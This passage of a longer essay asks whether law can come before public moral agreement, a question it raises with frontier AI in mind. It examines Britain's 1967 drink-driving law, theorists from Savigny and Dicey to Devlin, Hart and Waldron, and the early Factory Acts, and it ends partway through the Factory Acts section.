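# Can law come before public moral agreement on a new technological risk?

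## What does it mean for a law to come before a moral consensus?

Legal philosophers and sociologists have long argued over whether law follows the moral views of the people it governs or can move ahead of them. A common view is that law grows out of shared custom and that a statute at odds with custom will fail. The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha calls this family of ideas "the mirror thesis". Edwards (2015), in *The Alignment of Law and Norms*, describes several versions of it, including the claim that laws inconsistent with custom "will be ineffectual or illegitimate". If law works only where people already share the moral view behind it, strict law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would have to wait until the public agrees that some systems are wrong to build or release.

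A *moral premise* is the judgement about right, wrong or responsibility that a law needs to make sense, such as "a maker owes safety to strangers". A *moral consensus* is wide agreement on a moral premise that people also know to be widely shared, which is more than majority support for a bill. The philosopher Leslie Green (2013) notes in *Should Law Improve Morality?* that a norm can be shared in this way if each person believes that others accept it and that others believe the same of them, though some of those beliefs may be false.

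### Britain's Road Safety Act 1967

Luckin's *Anti-drink driving reform in Britain, c. 1920-1980* reports that British governments, MPs and the public all resisted reform of drink-driving law between the world wars, and describes a long "legislative paralysis". By the early 1960s it was an offence to drive while drink impaired one's ability to drive properly, but juries had to decide what counted as impaired, and they were lenient. In the last three months of 1964, London courts acquitted a third of the drivers sent for trial with more than 200 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood.

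Barbara Castle, the Minister of Transport, gave that figure to the House of Commons in February 1966, in the debate recorded in Hansard as *Road Safety Bill*. She proposed a fixed limit of 80 milligrams. She said that, according to research abroad, the risk of an accident was about double the average at that level and twenty times the average at 160. She also wanted the police to be able to stop any driver at random for a breath test. She told MPs that road deaths would not come down without "a profound change in public attitudes".

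A general election interrupted the bill. Castle brought it back in November 1966, again recorded in Hansard as the *Road Safety Bill*, but without the random tests. She still thought them fair, but enough people disagreed that she feared losing the public co-operation needed to change attitudes. But the British Medical Association had campaigned for the limit itself, the motoring organisations supported it, and the Conservative opposition accepted it. The Conservative spokesman, T. G. D. Galbraith, nevertheless put the mirror thesis briefly to the House. He called a law that "does not strike a response in people's hearts" very dangerous, citing American Prohibition.

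Parliament passed the Act in May 1967, and it took effect on 9 October. The police could now demand a breath test after an accident or a moving traffic offence, or if they suspected a driver had been drinking. The main penalty remained a year's loss of licence, as it had been since 1962.

Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by 66 per cent between September and October. In *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, the sociologist H. Laurence Ross (1981) compared this with weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking, and found only a small drop that could easily have been chance. The comparison is good evidence that the Act caused most of the fall, rather than the weather or a general change in driving. Publicity may have helped. Bennett and Westwick, in *Report on a study of Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967*, found that some observers credited a government advertising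 campaign and that many traffic officials doubted the gain would last. In May 1968, an MP told the Commons that the improvement had held, although people no longer talked about the breathalyser at parties (Hansard, 1968).

The officials turned out to be right. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1976) gives the longer run for Great Britain:

| Year | Deaths and serious injuries, 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Share of all deaths and serious injuries | Killed drivers who were over the limit |
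|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 26,325 | 25% | not available |
| 1967 | 23,143 | 23% | 25% |
| 1968 | 18,955 | 20% | 17% |
| 1970 | 22,316 | 22% | 21% |
| 1973 | 23,465 | 24% | 30% |
| 1975 (provisional) | 20,471 | 25% | 35% |

Night-time casualties fell by 28 per cent in two years, but about three fifths of that fall had disappeared by 1973. The count was lower in 1975, but casualties at other hours had fallen too, and the night-time share had returned to its original level. Among drivers who died, the proportion over the limit had doubled since 1968.

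Ross's explanation is that drivers at first overestimated their chance of being caught, then learned from experience how small it was. British police carried out about 70,000 breath tests in 1970; Sweden, with less than a sixth of Britain's population, carried out 48,000. Many police officers and judges disliked the Act. The government threw away hundreds of thousands of breath-test kits that had expired unused. Judges let drivers off on points of procedure. The Act required the test to take place "there or nearby", and one court decided that a driver's voluntary walk of 160 yards towards a police station broke that rule. Ross adds that these quarrels probably prolonged the deterrent effect by keeping the Act in the news.

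So the Act worked at first because drivers feared losing their licences, and it did not require them to change their moral views. The lack of moral agreement may have hurt the Act by influencing the people who had to apply it. Edwards argues that legal institutions tend to enforce the limits of what society tolerates rather than the letter of the statute. The British record is consistent with this but does not prove it. In an earlier article, *Law, science and accidents*, Ross had concluded that reviving the Act's effect was a matter of organisation, not new rules.

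Evidence on when the British came to think drink-driving shameful is much thinner than the evidence on casualties. Snortum (1990), in *Drinking-Driving Compliance in Great Britain*, examined the law as both a threat and a "moral eye-opener". He found that compliance improved substantially over the 1970s and 1980s. Circumstantial evidence suggested that legal threat, public education and moral persuasion had together caused this, but he could not attribute any direct causal influence to the Act. The figures for killed drivers suggest that the improvement came late in that period, at least among the worst offenders. Riley (1985), in *Drinking Drivers*, argued from the 1982 and 1984 British Crime Surveys that a significant minority of drivers remained beyond the reach of any change in law or enforcement.

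By the Act's fiftieth anniversary, attitudes to drink-driving had clearly changed. The road-safety body PACTS celebrated a "dramatic change in social attitudes", and the accident-prevention charity RoSPA reports that most people now consider drink-driving socially unacceptable. Drink-drive deaths fell from 1,640 in 1979 to 200 in 2015, according to the Department for Transport (2017). The limit stayed at 80 milligrams throughout in England and Wales, and Scotland lowered its own only in December 2014, so the limit itself cannot explain the 88 per cent fall. Safer cars, firmer policing and changed attitudes could each have contributed, but nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

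### Four things that are easy to confuse

"The public was behind it" can mean several different things, and in 1967 they came apart.

*Support for the rule* is the easiest to measure. Hansard (1967) records that in November 1967 an MP cited an Evening Standard poll that put support at 65 per cent in August and 69 per cent in November. This is only one newspaper poll, reported second-hand, but it agrees with the impression Castle got from the letters she received.

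*Acceptance of the moral premise* is a different matter, because a person can back a rule and only half believe the reason for it. The premise of the Act was that a driver over the limit does wrong even if he feels sober and drives well. Castle said that driving in that state was "just as wrong" as driving when visibly drunk. A month after the Act took effect, the MP Norman St John-Stevas proposed that motorists who failed the test be allowed to try to prove they were fit to drive, which would have meant giving up the premise. Galbraith, who accepted the limit, doubted that it was fair to disqualify a driver who showed no sign of drink for as long as one who plainly did.

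The *perceived norm* is what people believe most others do or approve of, which can differ from what others really think. When Castle dropped random testing, the Labour MP Alexander Lyon asked what sampling the government had done to find out whether the public objected. Castle cited the representations that MPs and her department had received. Galbraith told Lyon that most of his constituents regarded random checks as an infringement of liberty, but he produced no survey either. Both front benches were acting on a perceived norm. Surveys can measure perceived norms separately from moral beliefs. *Legal and social control of alcohol-impaired driving in California* (1997) reports that between 1983 and 1994 more Californians came to expect disapproval from friends and relatives if they drove after drinking, and more came to think it morally wrong to drive after heavy drinking. Perceived norms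 and moral beliefs can also change separately, and experimenters have since tested whether a law can change perceived norms on its own.

The last factor is *how much people care*. Castle complained in 1966 that the country accepted its road deaths "complacently", while random tests had aroused "almost hysterical" opposition in some quarters. A few people who feel strongly can outweigh many who mildly agree, because they are more likely to write letters. Sometimes hardly anyone cares. Norway's Act of 1936 took a step that no country had legislated before, but the Norwegian jurist Johannes Andenaes, quoted by Ross, reported that the two leading motoring journals did not mention it that year or the next.

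### Kinds of morality, kinds of offence

In his dispute with the judge Patrick Devlin over the enforcement of morals, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished positive morality from critical morality. *Positive morality* is the moral views a society actually holds, whether or not they are correct. *Critical morality*, in the wording that Caron takes from Hart in *The Legal Enforcement of Morals and the So-Called Hart-Devlin Controversy*, is the set of general principles "used in the criticism of actual social institutions including positive morality". Castle's case for the limit belonged to critical morality. She argued that drink above a certain level multiplies the danger to other people, whatever drinkers think of it. Galbraith's warning concerned positive morality.

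Whether a law comes before a consensus depends only on positive morality. A law can be good or bad whether it comes before public opinion or after it. Supporters of an early law may believe that critical morality is on their side, as supporters of Prohibition did, but that belief does not make the law right.

The 1967 offence was also unusual in being a *regulatory offence*, an act that is wrong because the law forbids it, not because people already condemn it. Nobody in 1960 thought it wicked to drive with 81 milligrams of alcohol in the blood, since almost nobody could have known they were doing so. In Hansard's *Road Safety Bill*, the Conservative MP Graham Page, who had put forward a similar bill before Castle's, compared his "drink limit" to a speed limit, which binds a driver however safely he is driving. The number is a convention. England, Wales and Northern Ireland still use 80 milligrams,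 the highest limit in Europe according to the BMA's *Evidence to support the asks in our alcohol, drugs and driving consensus* (2026). But the convention was attached to something people did condemn, driving while obviously drunk. That makes the Act a mixed case, and probably an easier one than a law whose whole subject is unfamiliar.

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible disaster or scandal that moves an issue onto the political agenda. The shock can make people care more without changing their minds about what is fair. The nearest thing to one here is the run of road deaths at Christmas 1966. The following February, the Labour MP Frank Hooley told the Commons that the toll had "outraged and shocked the entire nation" (Hansard, 1967). He asked for random tests to go back into the bill, but they were left out.

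### The three-date test

Determining whether a law came before a moral consensus requires three dates: when the legislature enacted it, when a majority came to support the rule, and when people widely accepted the moral premise. If acceptance came before enactment, the law followed the consensus. A law enacted before acceptance is evidence against the claim that law must wait if officials enforced it and most people obeyed, and evidence for the claim if it collapsed for lack of agreement. The order of the dates alone does not establish cause, because attitudes may change after a law for reasons that have little to do with it.

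The Road Safety Act became law in May 1967. A majority supported it by August 1967 at the latest, though a poll taken three months after the vote cannot show what the public thought on the day. Acceptance of the Act's premise can only be dated roughly. It was incomplete in 1967, probably spread during the 1970s and 1980s, and was general by 2017. The Act therefore came a decade or more before agreement on its premise, and at most a few months before majority support, if at all.

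Acceptance is the hardest of these dates to find, and for laws older than opinion polling, which began in the 1930s, it may be impossible. The surviving evidence is petitions, newspapers, speeches and verdicts, and most of it comes from campaigners or publishers. Verdicts are perhaps the best of these, since a jury that acquits a plainly drunken driver has put its own view ahead of the law. Obedience is poor evidence, because a driver who left his car at home in October 1967 may only have feared for his licence. Polls are of limited help because most ask about the rule and few ask what people believe their neighbours think. The Wolfenden Committee, which reviewed English law on homosexuality and prostitution in the 1950s, took evidence for three years but, as Caron recounts, could not discover an "unequivocal public opinion", so its members relied on their own conclusions.

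An elected body also seldom passes a law before anyone agrees with it, because a majority of legislators has to vote for it and most of them hope to be re-elected. Doctors supported the 1967 law first, then ministers, then both main parties, while much of the judiciary and the police were slower to accept it. "Before a consensus" therefore means before wide agreement, usually when some parts of society support a law and others do not yet. The need for support also shapes what legislators enact. If Galbraith was right, random testing was the proposal that offended most people's sense of fairness, and Parliament never enacted it. Britain's experience after 1967 is therefore a test of the part of Castle's plan that had the most agreement.

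## Must law rest on morals that people already share?

When Galbraith warned the Commons against laws that strike no response in people's hearts, he was drawing on an idea that German jurists, American sociologists and English judges had all defended. They did not all mean the same thing by it. "Law must rest on shared morals" has at least four readings:

- Existence: without shared morals, a society cannot have law.
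- Effectiveness: it can have the law, but people will not obey it and officials will not enforce it.
- Legitimacy: the law may work, but the legislature has no right to impose it.
- Interpretation: the law may work and bind people, but judges and officials who disagree about its moral premise will apply it inconsistently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* separates conceptual questions, such as what a legal system needs to exist, from evaluative ones, such as whether a legal rule gives anyone a reason to obey it. Law's existence is mainly a conceptual matter and its legitimacy an evaluative one. Its effectiveness and interpretation depend on how people behave, so historical evidence matters much more for those questions. In political argument, people often confuse these four questions. For example, a critic might show that a law will be hard to enforce and conclude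 that Parliament has no right to pass it, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

### Savigny, Sumner and Dicey

In 1814 the Heidelberg professor Anton Thibaut proposed a single civil code for all the German states. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny answered him the same year in *Of the Vocation of Our Age for Legislation and Jurisprudence*. He argued that law, like language, grows out of a people's customs and shared convictions without anyone designing it. As society becomes more complicated, trained jurists take over developing it on the people's behalf. Savigny thought a legislator could record and tidy this law, but that a code deduced from abstract principles would distort it. He accepted that rulers sometimes change a rule for political reasons, and advised them to do so rarely.

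The role Savigny gave to jurists weakens the claim considerably. Once specialists develop the law, most people may have no conviction about, say, the transfer of a mortgage, and the belief behind the rule may be shared only within one profession. Germany's civil code took effect in 1900, and jurists trained in the school Savigny had founded did much of the drafting. The long delay fits his advice, but the code still replaced a patchwork of regional laws that people had lived under for generations.

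William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, gave the claim its best-known American form in *Folkways* (1906). He used "folkways" for the habits a group falls into while meeting its needs. They become *mores* when people come to believe that the group's welfare depends on them. Sumner held that legislation comes out of the mores and, to be strong, "must be consistent with the mores". The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal quoted this passage in *An American Dilemma* (1944). Sumner thought that invented institutions rarely prospered. One of his examples was the American electoral college, which democratic habits turned into something unlike what its inventors had planned. Another was the South after the Civil War, where he believed that attempts to control relations between black and white people had proved only that "legislation cannot make mores".

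Myrdal, who studied those relations almost forty years later, regarded this as the old doctrine of laissez-faire in modern terminology, which holds that a law is useless if it agrees with the natural course of society, and ineffective and slightly harmful if it conflicts with it. Sumner's theory is also hard to test. He held that a society does not notice or record its own mores, so the most obvious sign that a law fitted them is that it succeeded, and any success or failure then confirms the theory. The Southern example is also doubtful because, while Sumner was writing, Southern legislatures were requiring racial segregation by statute, and were arguably helping to make the mores that he likened to a natural convulsion.

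Sumner was less absolute than his reputation suggests, since he allowed that "slow and long-continued effort" could modify the mores if the changes were small enough. Ball, Simpson and Ikeda (1962), in *Law and Social Change*, argue that he meant to specify the conditions under which law could bring about change. Success depended on how far convention had already fixed the behaviour and on whether legislators targeted outward conduct. On their reading, his central idea was that people can always perform a prescribed act but cannot always feel the prescribed emotion. Sumner also believed that repeated acts bring sentiments with them, which was how he explained the power of religious ritual. His own theory therefore implies that law could come before shared morals, by requiring acts that gradually produce the sentiments.

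People usually cite the English constitutional lawyer Albert Venn Dicey (1905) for the view that law follows opinion. His *Lectures on the Relation between Law and Public Opinion in England* argues that nineteenth-century English legislation depended closely on public opinion, but it limits the claim to that place and period. Dicey also defined public opinion narrowly, as the belief that particular laws are beneficial or harmful, held by the majority of those citizens who took an effective part in public life. This amounts to support for a rule within part of the population, which is far short of moral consensus.

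Dicey described three situations outside England in which law does not follow opinion. In some societies people live by custom and have no views about reform. In others a ruler such as Peter the Great imposes his own convictions. In France before 1789, reformers had no legislature capable of acting on their opinions. He found exceptions in England too. In 1829 the governing class extended religious toleration through the Roman Catholic Relief Act, against "the prejudices of the people". As a concession, the Act included clauses threatening Jesuits and monks with banishment, which nobody ever enforced. Other early reforms fared worse. Parliament repealed an Act to naturalise Jews the session after passing it, because of popular clamour, and a modest relief measure for Catholics in 1778 led to the Gordon Riots two years later.

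Dicey thought that even when law and opinion moved together, a statute often expressed the opinion of twenty or thirty years before, because legislators had formed their convictions when young. The delay could be longer. Bentham published his case against the usury laws in 1787, and Parliament did not fully repeal them until 1854. Parliament adopted free trade seventy years after Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*, and Dicey doubted that most people had ever followed the reasoning. He wrote that the majority accepted it "mainly on authority" after it became established policy. If he was right, most people accepted one of the century's main economic principles after it became law, and partly because it had.

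That observation leads to his best-known concession, that "laws foster or create law-making opinion". Every law rests on some general principle, which gains prestige when Parliament enacts the law. Even a law that fails can have this effect, because its supporters can say that it did not go far enough. The Divorce Act of 1857 made divorce easier to obtain, and in Dicey's view it also spread the idea that marriage is a contract, which people should be able to dissolve when it fails in its purpose. Although he is the author most often quoted for the view that law depends on opinion and not the reverse, he concluded that laws are at least as much a cause of such opinion as an effect. He did not measure these effects, and he admitted that law and opinion had become too mixed for anyone to say which had influenced the other more.

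### Devlin's argument

Patrick Devlin addressed a narrower subject, the criminal law, and gave the claim its most careful modern defence. He was replying to the Wolfenden Committee, which had recommended in 1957 that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should cease to be crimes. The committee reasoned that there must remain a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business". Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, gave no opinion on the recommendation and attacked the reasoning. His argument runs as follows:

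1. English criminal law already enforces moral principles. A murderer cannot plead that his victim agreed to die. If the law existed only to protect individuals, the victim could give up its protection. Since he cannot, murder must also be an offence against society.
2. A society is a community of ideas, including ideas about how its members should behave. Monogamy binds non-Christians in England because English society has adopted it and built family life around it.
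3. People who try to create a society without fundamental agreement about good and evil will fail, and a society that loses its agreement will disintegrate.
4. A society may use law to protect whatever it needs in order to survive. It punishes treason to protect its government and may punish immorality to protect its morals, so no theoretical limit marks off a private realm.
5. The morality in question is that of the reasonable man, or "the man in the jury box". A majority is not enough. An act counts as immoral if twelve people drawn at random could be expected, after discussion, to agree unanimously that it is.

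Devlin wanted practical limits on the law. He thought it should tolerate as much freedom as the integrity of society allows, punish only what arouses "a real feeling of reprobation", and respect privacy where possible.

Even if all five steps are sound, they establish only that a society may enforce the morality it has, not that it must wait for most people to accept a rule's moral premise before enacting the rule. Someone could accept them all and still support the Road Safety Act of 1967 because it would save lives.

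Devlin does come closer to the prohibition in his practical advice that "in any new matter of morals the law should be slow to act". He reasoned that indignation may fade within a generation and leave the law without the backing it needs, and that reformers would then find it hard to repeal the law without seeming to approve of the conduct. Because this warning is about laws made in passing outrage, it applies at least as much to a law that follows a scandal as to one that comes before any agreement.

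Devlin also warned that laws about morality will not work in the long run if jurors find them unacceptable. He pointed to cases in which a man under twenty-four was charged with having sex with a girl under sixteen. The man had a defence if he had reasonable cause to believe she was older. On paper the defence was hard to prove, yet juries hardly ever convicted a man who raised it, because they often thought the girl equally to blame. Judges kept telling them that the law was meant to protect young girls against themselves, but this made no impression. The Spectator's 1959 review, *The Judge and Wolfenden*, noted that Devlin made criminal law depend on morality for its enforceability as well as for its substance.

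Devlin also left much of the law out of his argument. He said regulatory offences rest on the opposite principle, that individual choice must give way to the convenience of the many. Magistrates dealt with most of these offences, and he thought they were more responsive than juries to what Parliament wanted. Peter Cane, in *Taking Law Seriously*, likewise describes the later quarrel between Devlin and Hart as one about the limits of the criminal law. Much modern legislation works through licences, inspections, civil penalties and damages, and Devlin's lecture gives little reason to think that such legislation needs the same depth of agreement as laws against serious crimes.

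### Can there be law without agreement?

Legal positivists deny that a rule must match anyone's morals to be law. Leslie Green (2009) writes in *Legal Positivism* that, on this view, law is a matter of what people have "ordered, decided, practiced, tolerated". A bad or widely hated statute is still law if somebody made it in a way that counts as lawmaking.

Law still requires some people to accept a way of making rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart set a low requirement: most people must obey most of the rules, and officials must accept the tests for recognising a valid rule as a common standard for their own work. Ordinary citizens may obey out of fear or habit, or without thinking about it. In the notes to *Should Law Improve Morality?*, Green points out that Hart contrasts this mass obedience with acceptance, rather than treating it as a form of acceptance. Officials need to agree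 on how Parliament makes law, but not with the laws it has made. The judges who let drivers off on points of procedure after 1967 evidently disliked the Act, but they treated it as law.

Hart thought that any society able to survive must have some rules against violence, theft and deception, because people are vulnerable to one another and resources are scarce. He therefore agreed with Devlin that a society needs some shared morality, but disagreed about how much. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) he objected that Devlin had offered no evidence that a society disintegrates when its members depart from its sexual morals. He thought the claim deserved no more respect than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality causes earthquakes. If Devlin meant instead that a society is identical to its morality at a given moment, then any change in morals would destroy one society and create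 another, and we could never say that a society had changed its morals and survived.

Devlin replied in a note to the 1965 edition of his essays. He had claimed only that departures from shared morals, like subversive acts, can threaten society, not that every one does. That is a fair reply, but it leaves little of his prediction. England and Wales legalised private homosexual acts between men over twenty-one in 1967, and society did not disintegrate. One reform in one country cannot refute a claim about what can happen, but it does show that a society can stop enforcing part of its morality through criminal law while a great many people still hold it.

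The existence reading therefore holds for a small core of rules about violence and property, and for the agreement among officials about how to recognise law, but not for particular statutes.

### Who may legislate on a disputed question?

Hart also had a moral objection. In an essay on the legal moralists, he complained that they fail to separate positive morality from critical morality. Devlin gives society a right to enforce the views its members hold, even if, as Hart says, those views rest on ignorance or prejudice. This shows that agreement is not enough to make a law just, but it does not show that a just law can do without agreement.

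In a 1966 essay reprinted in *Taking Rights Seriously*, Ronald Dworkin accepted that a community's morality matters and asked what belongs to it. He argued that to hold a moral position against a practice, a person must be able to give a reason, though not a whole philosophy. Prejudice, such as the belief that a group of people is inferior, does not qualify as a reason. Neither does disgust that has no further ground, a factual claim that is too implausible, or a view merely repeated from neighbours. The person must also apply the reason to similar cases, including his own conduct. In Dworkin's view, legislators should apply these tests to a public outcry before they treat it as morality.

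Devlin, by contrast, held that a moral judgement is a feeling that no right-minded person could act differently, and that disgust, when it is deep and not manufactured, is a good sign that conduct has reached the limits of toleration. He did ask society to look at the practice "calmly and dispassionately" first, which brings him a little closer to Dworkin. If Dworkin's sifting is right, though, a survey in which 80 per cent of people condemn a practice may contain far less moral agreement than the figure suggests. A legislature that could act only on agreement that survived the sifting would have to give up many laws that few people regard as illegitimate.

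In the 1960s most criminal-law theorists thought that Hart had won. The legal scholar Nicola Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, found that opinion had shifted. In 2013, "well over half" of the contributors to a special issue of the journal *Criminal Law and Philosophy* marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book thought Devlin had the better of the argument. Lacey's related chapter, *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)* (2023), connects the debate with a recent revival of legal moralism, the view that an act's immorality can be a reason to make it a crime.

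The contributors to one anniversary issue are not a representative sample of the profession. Siding with Devlin can also mean several things. In *Devlin was right* (1999), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (no relation to Ronald) agreed with Devlin that no principle forbids the state to punish conduct because it is immoral. One can believe that and still want legislators to work from critical morality and ignore popular feeling. The scholars were also judging whether law may enforce morals, so even if they all agreed with Devlin, that would not settle whether law may get ahead of morals.

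Two more recent philosophers treat moral disagreement as the reason for having law. Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), uses the term "circumstances of politics" for situations in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. If they agreed, they would have much less use for votes and statutes. On his account, a statute earns respect because a legislature reached it by a procedure that gave each side an equal say, so citizens who lost the vote can have a reason to comply even if they still think the law is mistaken. Scott Shapiro, in *Legality* (2011), compares laws to plans. He argues that communities face moral problems whose solutions are complicated, contentious or arbitrary, that informal custom handles these badly, and that the point of law is to settle them so that people can act together.

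The fixed drink-drive limit is an example of law coming before full moral agreement. Waiting until all drivers agreed on how much drink was too much would have meant waiting for them to solve the problem on their own.

Critics of Waldron reply that people also disagree about procedures. Some think a bare majority should decide, while others want courts to protect certain rights from majorities. If people need a procedure to settle disagreements about substance, they seem to need another to settle disagreements about that procedure, and so on without end. In practice, the regress stops when enough people tolerate the existing institutions. This is a kind of agreement about who decides, rather than about substance. It is fragile, because a minority that loses every vote on the matters it cares about most may reasonably stop regarding the procedure as fair.

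Green goes further and argues that legislatures should sometimes set out to change a society's morals. In the abstract printed in *Law and Morality* (2013), he argues that law can improve social morality and that it is often proper to try to use it that way. His example is sexual consent, where he wants the law to change what people regard as valid agreement. He cites England's Sexual Offences Act 2003, which defines consent as agreeing by choice with the freedom and capacity to choose. The idea that institutions may come before morals is old. *Can the Law Help Us to be Moral?* (Brownlee and Child, 2017) begins with a sentence from Kant, who expected a good constitution to produce good morals in a people, not the reverse.

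The same Act is a cautionary example. Green notes that it forbids anyone under sixteen to take part in any sexual touching, yet under official guidance prosecutors should not charge under-sixteens who consent. Presumably Parliament wanted to "send a message", but Green asks what the message is and who is meant to receive it.

These arguments refute the strong claim that a legislature may legitimately act only on a moral consensus. A weaker version has some merit. Imprisoning people for conduct that their whole society regards as innocent is harder to justify, partly because ordinary morality gave them no warning. Legislators can answer much of that objection by publicizing the law, delaying when it takes effect and starting with low penalties.

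### One rule, several reasons

The fourth reading sounds plausible because statutes often use moral words. If a law forbids "indecent" publications or requires "reasonable" care, and people disagree about what is decent or reasonable, two courts may give opposite answers on the same facts. In 1961 the House of Lords upheld a publisher's conviction for conspiring to corrupt public morals by publishing a directory of prostitutes. According to Hart, the prosecution had only to show that the accused had agreed to do or say something which a jury thought might lead another person morally astray. The offence depended almost entirely on the jury's moral views, so juries drawn from a divided public would reach different verdicts.

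A laboratory technician, by contrast, can apply a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol without any view about drinking. Shapiro makes this point central to his theory. He argues that a plan would be useless if people could understand it only by first settling the question it was meant to settle. Where Parliament has fixed a number, a date or a list, most of the moral argument has happened before a case reaches court.

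Numerical limits do not remove all argument, but the dispute over the driver's 160-yard walk was about the wording of the testing provision. People who completely agreed that drink-driving is wrong could still have disagreed about that wording.

People with different moral views can still share a rule. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, an idea he set out in a 1995 article and in *Legal Reasoning and Political Conflict* (1996). People agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest principle that explains it, while disagreeing about the deeper reasons. One person supports protecting endangered species because she thinks humans have duties to nature, another because he worries about the stability of ecosystems, and a third because she hopes an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same statute, and a judge can apply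 it to a listed species without choosing between their reasons. Sunstein thinks such agreements also let people live together with some mutual respect, because nobody has to see their deepest convictions lose in court.

Such agreements have a drawback, which appears when a new case fits some supporters' reasons but not others'. Suppose that a beetle has no medical use and the ecosystem would do well without it. Only the first supporter now has a reason to protect it, and if the statute leaves the point open, officials will have to choose between the reasons after all. A legislature can postpone this by listing the protected species and naming the body that may add to the list. But it cannot foresee every case, and a rule about something new will probably meet unforeseen cases sooner than a rule about something familiar.

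Some theories of interpretation give judges a larger moral role. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin argued that judges should read the law in light of the principles that best justify it as a whole. Even on this view, a judge's principle must be sound, but the public need not already hold it. How consistently a rule is applied depends less on whether the public agrees than on how much moral judgement the drafters leave to the people applying it and whether a higher court can settle their differences.

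### Whose agreement makes a law work?

The claim about effectiveness holds up better than the others. Devlin's juries are good evidence for it, since they could set a law aside and regularly did. In *The So-Called Hart-Devlin Controversy*, Caron drew the practical lesson that it is better to leave an area unregulated than to adopt rules that cannot be enforced.

Law does not always have to rest on morals that people already share, though. Catholic relief survived popular hostility in 1829. In the United States, Green cites research by Paul Robinson and John Darley that found a large gap between the criminal code and what the community thinks deserves punishment. American criminal law has continued to operate despite that gap, though the gap may reduce respect for the law and compliance with it. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* that either law or morality can prevail when the two conflict.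 A legislature cannot repeal a moral rule as it repeals a statute, but its enactments may set standards of honesty and humanity that eventually raise the morals of the time. He added that law very often fails to displace the old moral rule, which continues alongside the law that forbids what it requires.

These cases better support a narrower claim, that a law is in danger when it depends on the co-operation of particular people who reject its moral premise, such as jurors, police officers, inspectors or appeal judges. Their reluctance can matter more than public hostility. A law can last a long time without general agreement if few people have to co-operate, or if those who do are willing. Dicey thought it highly probable that in a democracy no law would long remain in force against the wishes of a distinct majority, but a majority can tolerate a law without sharing its morals.

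Some laws may need official support indefinitely. Green's example is copyright, a right that legislatures created and that seems to need continuing legal intervention. Copyright has lasted for centuries with that support, so a law can endure without becoming second nature.

To test the narrower claim, a researcher has to measure acceptance of the moral premise separately from the success of the law, or the test will be as circular as Sumner's theory. The cases also have to include laws that nobody remembers as triumphs or disasters. The researcher can then compare laws whose premise was accepted when they passed with laws whose premise was disputed, keeping penalties and the chance of detection similar. If moral agreement matters, the disputed laws should show more acquittals and fewer prosecutions for each known breach, and the difference should last. If the difference disappears once the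 government pays for proper enforcement, the cause was a shortage of money and staff. The Road Safety Act can't be used to separate the two explanations, because the British police both disliked the breath test and made little use of it.

If people go on obeying a law after enforcement slackens, the law has probably gained some support of its own, though they may just be obeying out of habit. The strongest evidence against the claim that law must rest on morals people already share would be a law that people obeyed for decades even though both the public and the enforcers rejected its premise. The best evidence for the claim would be a law that failed even though willing officials had the money and powers to enforce it.

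## How did workplace safety law pass while its moral premises were disputed?

In nineteenth-century Lancashire, many of the magistrates who enforced factory law owned mills. The local-history site One-Place Studies quotes the historian G. H. Tupling, who found that mill owners in Rossendale commonly ran their mills outside legal hours and employed underage children, and that the magistrates' fines were "too small to suppress" these practices. A law can therefore fail to stop the practices it bans when some of the people who apply it reject its moral premise.

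The disputed premise was that the state may override what an employer and a worker have agreed in order to protect the worker's health or safety. Opponents replied that adults can judge for themselves whether a job is worth its hardships, and that limiting their hours only makes them poorer. One MP argued, according to Hansard, that a ten-hour limit would be a "grievous tyranny" over people who had only their labour to sell.

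### The Factory Acts of 1802, 1833 and 1844

This argument hardly applied to the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802. The Act mainly protected pauper apprentices, children whom parish officials had sent to work in cotton and woollen mills, so there was no free bargain to override. It limited them to twelve hours' work a day and required their masters to give them some schooling. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint unpaid visitors to inspect the mills, and the Act created no paid inspectorate.

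The system soon deteriorated. Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* reports that a House of Lords committee documented the poor enforcement in 1819. Magistrates in many counties had appointed visitors at first, but they made fewer appointments over time, and the visitors rarely reported. Fewer and fewer owners registered their mills. Sir Robert Peel, the Act's chief promoter and father of the later prime minister, was one of the few who still did.

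But the Act did influence later arguments. Innes writes that supporters of further laws treated it as proof that Parliament had already conceded that factory conditions were its business, and said the only remaining questions were how far to regulate and how to make the rules work. This illustrates Dicey's point that even a failed law can lend prestige to the principle behind it. The Act influenced campaigners and legislators, though, and there is no sign that it changed the views of mill owners.

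The 1833 Act had more force. It banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, and created four salaried inspectors. UK Parliament's *Labour of Children, etc., in Factories Act 1833* opens by stating that children and young persons worked longer than was desirable for their "Health and Means of Education". It gives no such reason for limiting adults' hours.

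This allowed people who believed firmly in free bargaining to support the Act. Dicey quotes an 1833 letter from the economist J. R. McCulloch to Lord Ashley, who led the campaign in Parliament. McCulloch would have voted for Ashley's factory bill because he thought it absurd to claim that children could judge such matters for themselves, but he "would not interfere between adults and masters". In 1836 the free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden wanted to go further than the law and keep every child under thirteen out of the cotton mills. He hoped to see the day when this feeling was universal, so he evidently thought it was not yet.

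Public anger helped too. In 1830 Richard Oastler published *Slavery in Yorkshire*, which compared the county's mill children to West Indian slaves. Dicey thought the comparison grossly exaggerated, but he regarded the publication of Oastler's work as the true beginning of the factory movement. Campaigners knew that their best argument was an appeal to pity for children. The Peel Web's *Why parliament failed to control hours of work* reprints an 1833 speech in which a reformer named Condy admitted that stern Tory governments had passed the earlier Acts because campaigners had appealed to "the humanity of the nation".

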